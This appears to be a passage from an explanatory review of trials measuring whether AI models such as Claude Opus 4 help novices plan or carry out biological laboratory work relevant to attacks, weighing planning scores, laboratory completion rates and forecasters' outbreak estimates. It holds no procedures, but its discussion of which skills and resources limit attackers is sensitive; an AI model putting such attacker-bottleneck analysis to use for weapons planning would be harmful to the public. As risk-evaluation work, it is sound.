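Those students had teachers and working laboratories, so their results are weaker evidence about someone learning alone. The trial by Hong and colleagues is better evidence on that point, and it partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although the researchers had expected tacit knowledge to make this difficult. But only about 7 percent of that group finished all three core tasks.

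The two sides disagree more about which skills an attacker needs than about how hard each skill is. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgment is a real barrier to novices, but argue that the simplest route to serious harm requires only foundational skills. If they are right, the years it takes to become a good biologist offer little protection. Outsiders can't easily check this claim because the details that would settle it are hazardous.

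On infrastructure, Ho and Berg reply that many people already have access to suitable laboratories, legally or otherwise, and that some routes may not require one. Anthropic adds that falling prices and standardized kits have made materials less of a bottleneck. Ho and Berg's first point changes who the attacker is, though, because most people with access to a well-equipped laboratory have more training than the novice in Anthropic's policy. Someone like a recent science graduate in a junior laboratory job fits both descriptions, and may find the plan harder than the bench work. A planning trial is a better predictor of that person's success than of the success of someone working in a garage without that access.

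Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, so their trial has no bearing on whether a novice could obtain either.

### Whether the laboratory result undermines the 2025 trials

Model quality doesn't easily explain why Anthropic's results differ from the laboratory result, because Claude Opus 4 was available in both studies. Novices wrote much higher-scoring plans with it in Anthropic's trial. A few weeks later, other novices had access to the same model and its competitors, but they finished all three core laboratory tasks no more often than people without that access.

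The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's headline figure measures partial progress and Hong and colleagues' main measure was completion. When like is set beside like, the pattern is similar:

- **Partial progress.** People with Claude got more of the plan right, and people with AI in the laboratory got through more of the steps. The gain was much larger on paper.
- **Completion.** No plan was free of critical failures, with or without Claude, and few people finished the core laboratory tasks in either group.

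In both settings, AI helped novices get further through the task, but few or none of them finished it. The laboratory trial therefore gives no reason to doubt that Opus 4 improved the plans, but it is grounds for not reading 2.53× as an estimate of how much the model would multiply anyone's chance of success.

It also does not prove that the true multiple is lower, because the interval for the core tasks, 0.24 to 2.62, just includes 2.53. The trials also covered different parts of the process. Anthropic's participants had to choose an approach and plan how to obtain what they needed, while Hong and colleagues set the goals, provided the materials and split the work into separate tasks. If AI helps most with choosing a route and finding sources, their design would have missed much of the benefit.

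Each kind of study can mislead in both directions.

| Study | Why it might overstate real uplift | Why it might understate real uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Graders reward partly correct plans, and nobody has to carry them out | Participants have only days, and the model cannot help with problems that arise during the work |
| Computer tasks | The questions are already framed and have clear answers | Participants may use the models badly, and organizers may supply key sources |
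| Laboratory trial | The organizers supply the laboratory, and the tasks may be simpler than real ones | Participants have weeks instead of a year, less motivation than an attacker, and models that soon become outdated |

The time limit may be the most serious problem for laboratory trials. Participants in the Active Site trial could use AI only during sessions and could not study the tasks at home, while an attacker could use AI and study at any time for a year. In an account published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, warns that such trials measure a model's ability and its users' skill together. If people are slow to learn how to use a new model, the trial will underestimate what the model could eventually help them do. Righetti still thinks the result should lower estimates of the risk from mid-2025 models, because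 most experts had expected a larger effect.

Laboratory trials are also too slow to guide a release. Developers usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it, but this trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Righetti suggests running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests. Planning trials could be checked this way. If one model raised plan scores much more than another but produced no more success in the laboratory, developers would have good reason to stop relying on the scores.

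Success in the laboratory is itself an imperfect guide to the risk of an attack. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the internet group completed the core tasks, a fivefold uplift. The median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 slightly more than doubled, from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. These estimates are judgments and include accidental outbreaks as well as deliberate ones, but they imply that even an uplift measured in the laboratory should not be put directly into a calculation of risk.

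The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. After they learned the 2025 outcome, their median prediction for the AI group was 7 percent in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. They made those predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues reported how many of the failures had begun with bad advice that newer models no longer give.
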